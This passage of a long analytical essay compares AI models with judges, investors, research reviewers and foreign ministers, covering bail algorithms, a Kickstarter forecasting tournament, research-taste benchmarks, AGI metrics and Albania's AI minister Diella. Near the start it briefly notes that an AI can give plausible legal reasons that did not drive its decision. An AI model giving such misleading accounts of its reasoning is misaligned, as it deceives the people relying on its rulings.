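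The judges also rarely explained their departures from the rules. In the war crimes case, none mentioned sympathy, and in the accident case, most opinions did not discuss how the limit would affect the victim. The Kansas supreme court, by contrast, struck down the limit in a ruling that other courts and the public could read and criticise. When a judge bends a rule without saying so, the losing side has no stated reason to challenge on appeal. This is a serious objection to treating the judges' departures as wisdom, even if rules should sometimes bend.

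Posner notes that an AI can give plausible legal reasons that did not drive its decision. Consistency is also harder to achieve across different case files than on one. Posner and Saran cite earlier research in which some models changed their answers to up to half of a set of hypothetical disputes when asked the same question again. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

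In both experiments, the judges worked alone and under time pressure, without clerks, colleagues or an appeal. A real court would probably have corrected some of their mistakes. The experiments show that recent models can apply a known rule more reliably than a hurried judge, but they can't show which has better judgement, because Klerman and Spamann decided the right answer in advance.

### Bail decisions in New York

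Bail decisions largely avoid this dispute, because the judge mainly has to make a prediction. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should go home or wait in jail for trial. New York law directed judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published in 2018 by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, compared judges with an algorithm using about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm, which was much simpler than a language model, combined many decision trees to estimate each defendant's risk from age, current charges and criminal record.

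Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm considered riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. But this alone does not prove that the algorithm would make better decisions overall. Only released defendants have the chance to miss court, so nobody knows whether those whom judges jailed would have appeared if the algorithm had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

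Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released is risky because judges see things that the data leave out. Suppose two men have identical records, but one arrives in court with his family and the other tells the judge he plans to leave the state. The judge releases the first and jails the second. If researchers assume the second man would have behaved like the first, they will make the algorithm look better than it is.

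Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges. Cases reached the judges in a courthouse more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Every outcome in both groups is on record, so the researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released.

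The algorithm did better than the judges. Strict judges jailed more people, but they did not consistently choose the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released.

This method can test only decisions to jail more people. To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm rank everyone, the researchers had to assign outcomes to jailed defendants based on similar defendants who had been released. They then checked how the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones. In their main simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. The researchers also found that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time, which partly answers the objection that judges were pursuing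 other goals.

A 24.7% reduction in crime means that judges' decisions led to about 1.3 times as much crime as the algorithm's would have, and 41.9% fewer people in jail means that judges jailed about 1.7 times as many. Both gains are far below a factor of ten, but in a city that handles over 100,000 such cases a year, either would affect thousands of people.

The same gap in the evidence affects any institution that approves some applications and rejects others. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and a drug regulator rarely learns how many lives a rejected drug would have saved. The solution that worked for bail requires thousands of similar cases assigned almost at random to officials who differ in strictness, so it can't be used to evaluate a cabinet's decision against a war.

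### Appeals and sentences in 2026

Tests on real cases don't rely on invented facts, but they have other problems. Posner and Saran list several: the correct ruling is often unclear, the model may have seen the outcome in its training data, and most disputes settle without a published opinion. Published cases are therefore another selective sample, like the defendants whom judges released.

*AppellateGen* (2026) tests whether models can write appellate judgments and uses another model to grade them. Four legal experts checked 50 cases, and their agreement with the AI grader on the outcome category was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher on some other qualities, such as the logic of the reasoning. A grader with this accuracy can help compare models, but is too weak to show that a model decides appeals better than a court does.

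In August 2026 Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, described a test in which a model acted as an advocate and answered judges' questions from *TikTok v. Garland*, a case in the federal appeals court in Washington. On one question, the model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. Its answers also had weaknesses, including on a question that contained a made-up ruling. The case dates from 2024, so the model's training data may have included accounts of the hearing. The test also measured advocacy, which is a different skill from deciding a case.

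The most favourable result for AI comes from criminal sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from models and judges with the judges' average sentence. All the models were closer to that average than the judges were. The paper presents this as a sign of accuracy, but states that nobody knows the correct sentence.

That view has some mathematical support. Whatever the correct sentence is, the average of several judges' sentences is at least as close to it as their individual sentences are on average. If the correct sentence is five years and three judges give two, four and nine years, their average is exactly right, while the judges miss by about 2.7 years on average. But if all three are too harsh and give six, eight and ten years, a model that matched their average of eight would be wrong by three years, the same as the judges'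 average error.

A court could also reduce random differences between judges without AI by averaging three judges' sentences in each case, though this would take three times as many judges' hours.

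## Strategic choices: picking ventures and research projects

An investor who backs one company instead of another eventually sees which did better. That makes the choice easier to check than a judge's sentence, which nobody can check afterwards for correctness. Officials make similar choices when they award research grants, and boards make them when they decide what to build.

### A tournament on live Kickstarter campaigns

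In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people to predict which ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund proposed products. They chose 30 live American technology campaigns that each sought at least $10,000, for products including a modular vacuum cleaner, a ring for people who work mostly by keyboard, and an app for finding basketball games. The models and people all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages. The summaries left out how much money each campaign had raised so far.

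Nineteen models took part, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude and Grok 4. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order swapped the second time, making 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. A project's rank for each model depended on how many comparisons it won.

The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, had each judge three pairs of projects, and combined their answers into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training and experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting ranked all 30 projects on paper. They worked on camera, without AI or search engines.

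Everyone made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive before they knew the results. Three campaigns closed during those days, and the other 27 closed between 5 and 29 November.

A prospective test like this one prevents a model from answering from memory. A model choosing between two companies founded in 2015 may recall from its training data which one went bankrupt. All 30 Kickstarter campaigns began after the models' training data ended, so the data could not include how much they raised. The models could still use what they had learned about earlier campaigns, just as investors draw on experience.

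### How the models, managers and investors did

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank and n is the number of projects, then without ties it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. The table's last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

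| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best investor put 33% of pairs in the wrong order, 1.6 times Gemini's 21%. That difference is large for anyone who picks ventures for a living, but it is far less than a factor of ten.

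The comparison also favours AI somewhat, because picking the best of 19 models leaves more room for luck than picking the best of three investors. The p-value for the difference between Gemini and the best investor was 0.063, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But the 19 models' average correlation was 0.51, slightly above the best investor's. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest models.

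A crude rule that ranked every physical product above all the software, and ordered each group at random, would have put about 69% of the pairs in the right order, matching the best investor. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Such a rule is easy to find with hindsight, so this doesn't prove that an investor should have used it. But it suggests that the human forecasters were fairly easy to beat, much like Tetlock's political experts, who did worse than simple formulas.

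The managers' result in the last column looks surprisingly good. The ring raised $481,926 and the vacuum cleaner $428,684, together 78% of the money raised by the top five, so a forecaster's score depended mostly on spotting those two products. The managers collectively spotted both, although their combined ranking of the other projects was close to random. For a fund that depends on a few big successes, their ranking would have been more useful than the best investor's.

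### Combining the forecasts

Csaszar and colleagues tried several ways of combining rankings, and almost none beat Gemini alone. Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Adding the ranking from GPT-5 Mini, the smaller model that came closest to Gemini, raised it to 0.77, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Combining the three best models gave a correlation of about 0.69.

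Condorcet's jury theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that all voters are equally accurate. Suppose one of three independent forecasters is right 79% of the time and the other two are each right 56% of the time. The majority is right only 70% of the time, because the two weaker forecasters can outvote the strong one. The models' errors also overlapped. Most of the GPT-5 versions produced rankings that correlated with one another at 0.80 or more.

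Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds a human check to a more accurate model and gets worse decisions. They may be right about this narrow task. But their advice to rely on the single best model is hard to follow, because nobody knew which one it was until the campaigns had closed. A company that chose by general benchmark scores might have picked a Claude model, and those finished near the bottom of the 19. The study also combined finished rankings, so it offers little evidence about people who discuss a case with an AI before deciding.

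### Less noise, more shared error

Csaszar and colleagues give three main reasons why a model might judge ventures better than an investor. It can process many weak signals at once without fatigue, its training covers far more products than any investor has seen, and its judgements contain less noise. People often give different answers to the same question on different days, while a model with fixed settings is more consistent. The researchers add, more cautiously, that AI may reduce individual biases such as overconfidence, though models can also pick up biases from their training data.

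The tournament did not test these explanations separately, and some results fit them poorly. The smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest, which is odd if broad knowledge is the main advantage. Models that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, tended to rank the ventures better, which the researchers take as a sign that reasoning matters more than recall. This evidence is weak because there were only 19 models, several of them closely related.

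The possible drawback is what they call a shift "from idiosyncratic human error toward systematic model error". Suppose ten funds each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good venture, and their errors are independent. All ten would reject the same good venture about six times in a million. If they all adopt the same model, which wrongly rejects 20% of good ventures, each fund makes fewer mistakes, but all ten reject the same one in five good ventures. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated employers using language models to rank applicants.

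Real investors copy one another and follow fashions, so their errors are not independent either. Shared errors are in one way easier to correct, because a tester who finds a flaw in a widely used model can warn all its users at once. But until someone finds the flaw, no rival fund is making different choices that would expose it.

### Choosing between safety research proposals

Models have done much worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who read it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

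The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the right answer is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that researcher's choice 60% of the time. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two other researchers who had read the same proposals but had not discussed them with the first. Those scores matched the first researcher's choice 77% of the time.

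Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. If all 19 models in the study had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but the evidence is weak.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test.

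The human figure of 77% applies to pairs on which somebody was very sure after talking to a colleague, and the models had no such conversation. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so an agency that asked one safety researcher to pick between two typical proposals could not count on a second researcher to agree.

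Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so models are less consistent than assumed in the Kickstarter study's argument about noise. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question behind them, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

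### Designing experiments with a score to follow

Researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste", meaning a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In early results from P-Zero Research, reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable results. The full study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), followed in October. It gave models and 24 experts eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data for a model.

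The model or expert describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI coder carries it out and reports the score. The model or expert then designs another, and continues until it has used 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each problem. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

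Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of the problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.85, which is consistent with a tie. The newer Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 across seven problems, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, so its advantage was much larger in cost than in use of experiments.

A multiplier has a true zero, so ratios between multipliers are meaningful. The best multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and Opus 5.5, but this does not mean the results became 85 times better. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months. When progress on a problem has become very slow, a small improvement in the final score can equal many hours of chip time.

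The models still had weaknesses that matter in research. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no new inventions in 540 of the models' final submissions, though they found none in the experts' submissions either.

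### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that the Kickstarter tournament and TasteVal score a choice by what happened, while TASTE scores it by expert opinion. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so a model that prefers a project the expert disliked is marked wrong even if the project would have led to a breakthrough. The models' low scores on TASTE could therefore partly reflect the experts' errors.

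This cannot be the whole explanation. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, asked models to predict a real outcome, how quickly papers would gather citations, and they did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research quality, but that does not explain why the models failed to predict them.

The kind of task probably matters more. TasteVal gives models a problem and tests how they investigate it, whereas TASTE tests judgements about whether a whole project is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same divide in political science. The newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

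*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research up to 2025, with the papers that scientists published in 2026. The proposals covered the same topics and methods as the papers but rarely contained the same concrete plans. Experts who reviewed both without knowing which were which rated the AI proposals lower, with the largest gap on expected success. Models may be able to identify what a field is working on but not which projects will succeed.

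Another difference is that a model in TasteVal sees a score after each experiment and can drop an idea that fails. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The experts whose work set the standard could also see their scores, so Opus 5 had less information than they did.

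The Kickstarter models received no feedback during the tournament, but their training data probably included many earlier campaigns and the sums they raised. The record of research projects is much poorer. Scientists often don't publish their failures, and rejected projects, like jailed defendants, leave no outcome to learn from.

A ministry that awards thousands of similar small-business grants could collect a record like Kickstarter's and test models on it, but it would have far less evidence for deciding whether to fund a new type of nuclear reactor. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute critics who think strategy depends on new causal theories, which past cases cannot supply. Their forecasters also had no influence on the campaigns, whereas a minister who chooses a programme has to carry it out, often against opponents who want it to fail.

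## Measuring a model against a particular official: foreign policy

To show that a model judges foreign policy better than a particular foreign minister, a researcher would need a list of the minister's decisions, drawn up before anyone checked how they turned out. The model would need the cables, intelligence reports and private conversations that the minister had at the time, and no later information. Someone would then have to judge who decided better in each case. If the minister imposed a sanction and the model would have waited, that person could observe the results of the sanction but not those of waiting.

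The Kickstarter and bail studies got around this problem, but a foreign minister's decisions change the outcome, and no two of them are alike.

### Representing, inferring and specifying

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning workshop in July, groups the difficulties under three headings: representing the situation, inferring the truth about it and specifying what counts as success.

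A test usually represents a situation as a short briefing and a list of options. That works for the board game Diplomacy, where players can make only the moves that the rules allow. Real governments can agree to drop the rules, or even the institutions that enforce them, and they can invent moves that aren't on any list. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A multiple-choice test that offered only an air strike, a blockade or a protest would give no credit for thinking of such a promise.

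A state's intentions are hard to infer because states hide them and lie about them. In early 2022 Russia massed troops near Ukraine while its officials denied planning an invasion, and several European governments doubted that it would attack. Russia invaded within weeks, which settled the question. It is much harder to score an official who takes a threat seriously, responds firmly and then sees nothing happen, because the rival may have been bluffing or the response may have deterred an attack.

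People who have all the facts can still disagree about whether a policy succeeded. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. An official who worried mainly about enrichment could call it a success, while one who worried about Iran's influence in the region could call it a failure. Governments also often want legitimacy, trade and re-election at the same time. Pozniak and Sania conclude that defining success is "partly a political act", and that a good test should reward a system for making trade-offs visible instead of forcing a single answer.

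### Twelve papers out of 79,954

To find out how much research exists, Pozniak and Sania ran a keyword filter over 79,954 records, nearly all of them titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and April 2026. GPT-5.5 then labelled 1,370 of these and accepted 413 as broadly relevant, but most of the 413 concerned cyber attacks, online propaganda or bargaining in general. The researchers checked the closest matches themselves.

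Only twelve papers evaluated AI on foreign policy or a close substitute for it. Seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five tested real-world statecraft more directly, but some of them, including the wargames of Lamparth and colleagues and of Rivera and colleagues, used fictional crises.

The twelve papers' share of the total, 0.015%, is not very informative because most AI research has nothing to do with government. The count is also probably too low. It omits Payne's nuclear games and a 2025 benchmark of foreign policy decisions by Jensen and colleagues, which Pozniak and Sania cite. Governments may also run classified tests. Still, the public evidence would be thin even with five times as many papers.

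### Testing parts of the job

Pozniak and Sania do not want a league table of models ranked by diplomatic skill. They propose to divide the work of a foreign ministry into tasks small enough to test, and they give an example for each stage:

| Stage | Task | What a test could score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the parties, their interests and their limits | Coverage, sources, omissions |
| Analysis | Detect signs of escalation | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to deception |
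| Strategy | List policy options | Trade-offs, legality, peaceful alternatives |
| Execution | Review the wording of a draft | Accurate citations, obligations, ambiguities |
| Monitoring | Track compliance with an agreement | Sources, consistency over time, conflicting evidence |

Researchers would write a "task card" for each task. A card for detecting escalation would set out the scenario, the real signals, the misleading ones and when the system should express uncertainty. It would also separate what a grader can check directly from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. Where possible, the test would compare people alone, the model alone and people working with the model. A person would remain accountable at every stage.

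This is a sensible way to find out whether a ministry should use a model for a given job. However, a minister already delegates most of these tasks, so the tests compare the model with the minister's staff. Even if a model beat the staff at all five tasks, the minister would still have to choose from the list of options, decide how much risk to accept and judge whether parliament would agree. A model could also do each task well but fail to combine them, for example by identifying everyone's interests accurately and then prioritising the wrong one.

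### Universal intelligence

Perhaps a general measure of intelligence could replace a test of foreign policy. If a model were far more intelligent than the minister, we might expect it to judge better too. To compare them, we would need to score both on the same scale.

The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate and that gives out rewards. The score is

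Υ = the sum, over all such environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

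Because of the weights, performance in foreign policy has almost no effect on the total. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts about a millionth as much, and a description of world politics would need far more than 20 extra bits. A model could therefore score higher than a minister on this measure by doing better at guessing games with biased coins, even if it were worse at diplomacy.

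Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition and "not a practical test", and say they do not know how well a human would do. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness say that building a practical test from it is "not straightforward". A minister could in principle take an approximate version by playing many small computer games for points, but the result would tell us little about the minister's work.

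The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects this use of the principle. There is also a practical reason to doubt it in diplomacy, because a rival who wants to deceive will try to make the simplest explanation the wrong one.

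### IQ tests and the AGI score

An IQ score averages results on short puzzles, such as vocabulary questions, patterns and memory tasks, whose right answers the test's designers fix in advance. Legg and Hutter point out that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10 or, if it follows the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, with 58, but only 10 counts as correct. A foreign minister who has watched a rival keep four promises can't be sure the rival will keep the fifth, because no one has fixed the answer in advance.

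Ministers do not have to take an IQ test, and hardly any have published a score. A high score would also be weak evidence of good judgement in foreign policy. Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's foreign minister, scored 129, higher than about 97% of people, when the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the defendants at Nuremberg after the Second World War. In 1939 he had wrongly advised Hitler that Britain would not go to war over Poland.

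IQ tests have some predictive value for people because those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. That pattern is less dependable in AI models. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted tests of human abilities for AI and found very uneven results. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and they weight ten abilities equally. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. It scored 57% overall, compared with 27% for GPT-4. The project's website gives no scores for newer models.

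The total depends heavily on the averaging method. Equal weights give hearing, which includes keeping a musical beat, as much influence as reasoning. If we leave out hearing, vision and speed, GPT-5's average rises to 63%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses an average that penalises uneven abilities, which gives the same model about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness. A model that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, a serious handicap in negotiations that last for years.

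No minister has an AGI score either, but a score of 100% stands for an idealised adult who has mastered every ability on the list, so most people, including many ministers, would presumably fall short of it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge, which includes most of what distinguishes a foreign minister from other educated people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with naming its comparison group precisely, but objects that it does not settle whether a model passes if it performs only when prompted. That question matters for this comparison because a minister often has to notice a problem before anybody asks about it.

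A newer proposal would at least supply human scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system would get a percentile for each of ten mental faculties, including social cognition. But a system in the 99th percentile would have outperformed 99% of ordinary adults, and the sample would almost certainly contain no foreign ministers. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers do not fill jobs with people picked at random. Burnell and colleagues themselves insist that such tests cannot replace a trial of the system in the work it will do.

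These schemes, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, can show whether models are improving, but not whether a particular model would make better decisions than a particular minister.

### How much of a leader's record is luck

Another approach is to judge officials by what happened to their countries rather than by their individual decisions. Economists have tried this with national leaders, using economic growth as the measure.

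Voters and coup plotters are more likely to remove a leader when the economy is weak, so a simple comparison of growth rates would mislead. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the economy did not determine when they died. They compared the change in growth around each death with the country's usual ups and downs. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, growth varied 31% more after the deaths than expected. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average, roughly the top sixth, adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. They found this effect in autocracies but not in democracies.

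In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) measured how well the identity of the leader explained growth in each country, then shuffled the order of the leaders a thousand times and measured again. The real order explained 27.5% of the variation, and the shuffled orders explained 24.4% on average, even though they often credited leaders with years when someone else was in charge. Most of the apparent fit therefore came from chance and from trends unrelated to who was in office.

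The remaining gap is small but unlikely to be chance, since only three of the thousand shuffles did as well as the true order. It also understates the influence of leaders, because a shuffled term can still overlap with the real one. After correcting for this with simulations, Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. The other 76% includes everything else that moves an economy, not just luck. They found little evidence of an effect in democracies, perhaps because elections produce leaders of more similar quality. They also found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' results. The clearest effects were among sports coaches, who have many games and an undisputed score.

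These studies show that leaders as a group matter, but not which leaders are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the effect of each of 650 leaders on growth, and found only about 45 whose effect they could distinguish from zero. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave more accurate estimates of their effects than using average growth during each leader's time in office.

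In their simulations, the quality of leaders varies by about 1.5 percentage points of growth, but a country's growth varies by about 5 points from year to year for other reasons. Averaging over a four-year term reduces this noise to 2.5 points (5 divided by the square root of 4), which is still larger than the typical difference between leaders. The noise would take about 11 years to shrink to 1.5 points, and even then it would be as large as the effect researchers are looking for.

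In a single case, a good decision can also turn out badly by chance. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger lays out 20 ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. If we judged the two players by results, we would wrongly conclude that the second was the better decision-maker.

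Measuring a model against an official is even harder in foreign policy. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that they might have missed an effect. They later studied assassination attempts on leaders between 1875 and 2004, and Kellogg School of Management (2008) reports that assassinations can affect how intense small conflicts become. Research on foreign ministers is mostly about other questions. For example, *War, Performance and the Survival of Foreign Ministers* (Bäck, Teorell and colleagues, 2021) is about how long ministers keep their jobs. Malis (2021) uses the appointments of American ambassadors to study how diplomacy affects exports and military disputes. Exports and disputes can be counted, but neither measures the quality of a particular decision.

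### How many decisions a fair test needs

Suppose, despite all this, that a trusted panel could mark each decision as a success or a failure. The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the difference between the model and the minister. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true success rates are p and q, the number needed on each side is roughly

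n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. For a minister who succeeds 60% of the time and a model that succeeds 70% of the time, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350.

| Minister's success rate | Model's success rate | Scored decisions needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | about 9,300 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
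| 60% | 96% | about 17 |

In the last row, the model cuts the error rate from 40% to 4%, an order of magnitude. The formula is rough when errors are this rare, but an exact test needs about 22 decisions. If the panel scored one major decision a week, it could detect a tenfold advantage in about five months. Detecting the difference between 60% and 70% accuracy would take almost seven years, longer than many foreign ministers stay in office.

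A test can need fewer cases if the model and the minister judge the same cases and usually agree. At best, if the model corrects some of the minister's errors and adds none of its own, fewer than 80 cases could be enough to tell 60% accuracy from 70%.

A tenfold advantage would therefore show up quickly wherever people can score the decisions reliably, but poor scoring can hide it. If the panel marks 30% of decisions wrongly, at random, the minister who succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 54% of the time, and the model that succeeds 96% of the time appears to succeed only 68%. The minister then appears to make about 1.5 times as many errors as the model, instead of ten times as many, and the number of decisions needed to detect the difference rises from 17 to about 180.

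More cases can make up for random mistakes, but not for bias. If the panel consists of retired diplomats who share the minister's outlook, they may mark every departure from it as an error, and a larger sample will make the wrong result look more certain. A panel chosen by the company that sells the model could be biased in the model's favour.

Some of the tasks that Pozniak and Sania list avoid most of this trouble. Lawyers of different political views can usually agree on whether a reviewer missed an obligation in a draft treaty, so a ministry could test for a tenfold advantage with a few dozen drafts. It could not test the decision to sign the treaty this way, because lawyers who agree about the text may still disagree about whether the country should accept it.

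## AI in government: a minister, advisers and the dispute over handover

Governments have begun to give AI systems official work without waiting for tests like these. Albania went furthest in September 2025, when it named an AI system, Diella, as a minister.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain state documents through the Albanian government's website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and oversee all public procurement. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption",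 since nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella.

*Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In law, the answer is Rama, because President Bajram Begaj made him directly responsible for Diella in the decree that appointed him prime minister. But a prime minister can't read the file on every contract, and when the government announced Diella's appointment, it did not explain which officials would check its work.

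Almost a year later, Diella had still not started work on tenders. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) described a more modest plan in which Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had promised that auditors could examine Diella's decisions but had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. Meanwhile, the avatar appeared at international conferences, Jakes reported in the *New York Times*. In September 2026, Rama told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

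Diella's record so far shows that a chatbot can help people with paperwork. It is not evidence that AI awards contracts better or worse than officials do, because Diella has made no known awards to compare with theirs.

In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews reports orders to seize more than €40 million in assets and allegations of kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the investigation continued. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That goes beyond the evidence, since Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times traced some dubious online stories about Diella to Russian sources.

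The allegations do show what an honest evaluator could miss. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors believe the group used threats and violence to make companies withdraw complaints about tenders. An AI that read only the remaining documents would see a tender nobody had challenged. An official could also write the requirements for a software contract so that only a friend's company can meet them, and an AI that applied those requirements perfectly would pick that company.

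In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a similar argument about the United States, where the Department of Government Efficiency planned to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They accept that AI is well suited to finding outdated rules in a huge body of text, but they expect this tool to serve the partisan aim of the people behind the plan. They want independent inspectors, backed by law, to oversee how agencies use AI.

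### Cadets, civilians and an AI adviser

Far more officials use AI as an adviser than as a replacement. American forces, for example, use the Maven Smart System to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders still have to decide which of the system's recommendations to accept.

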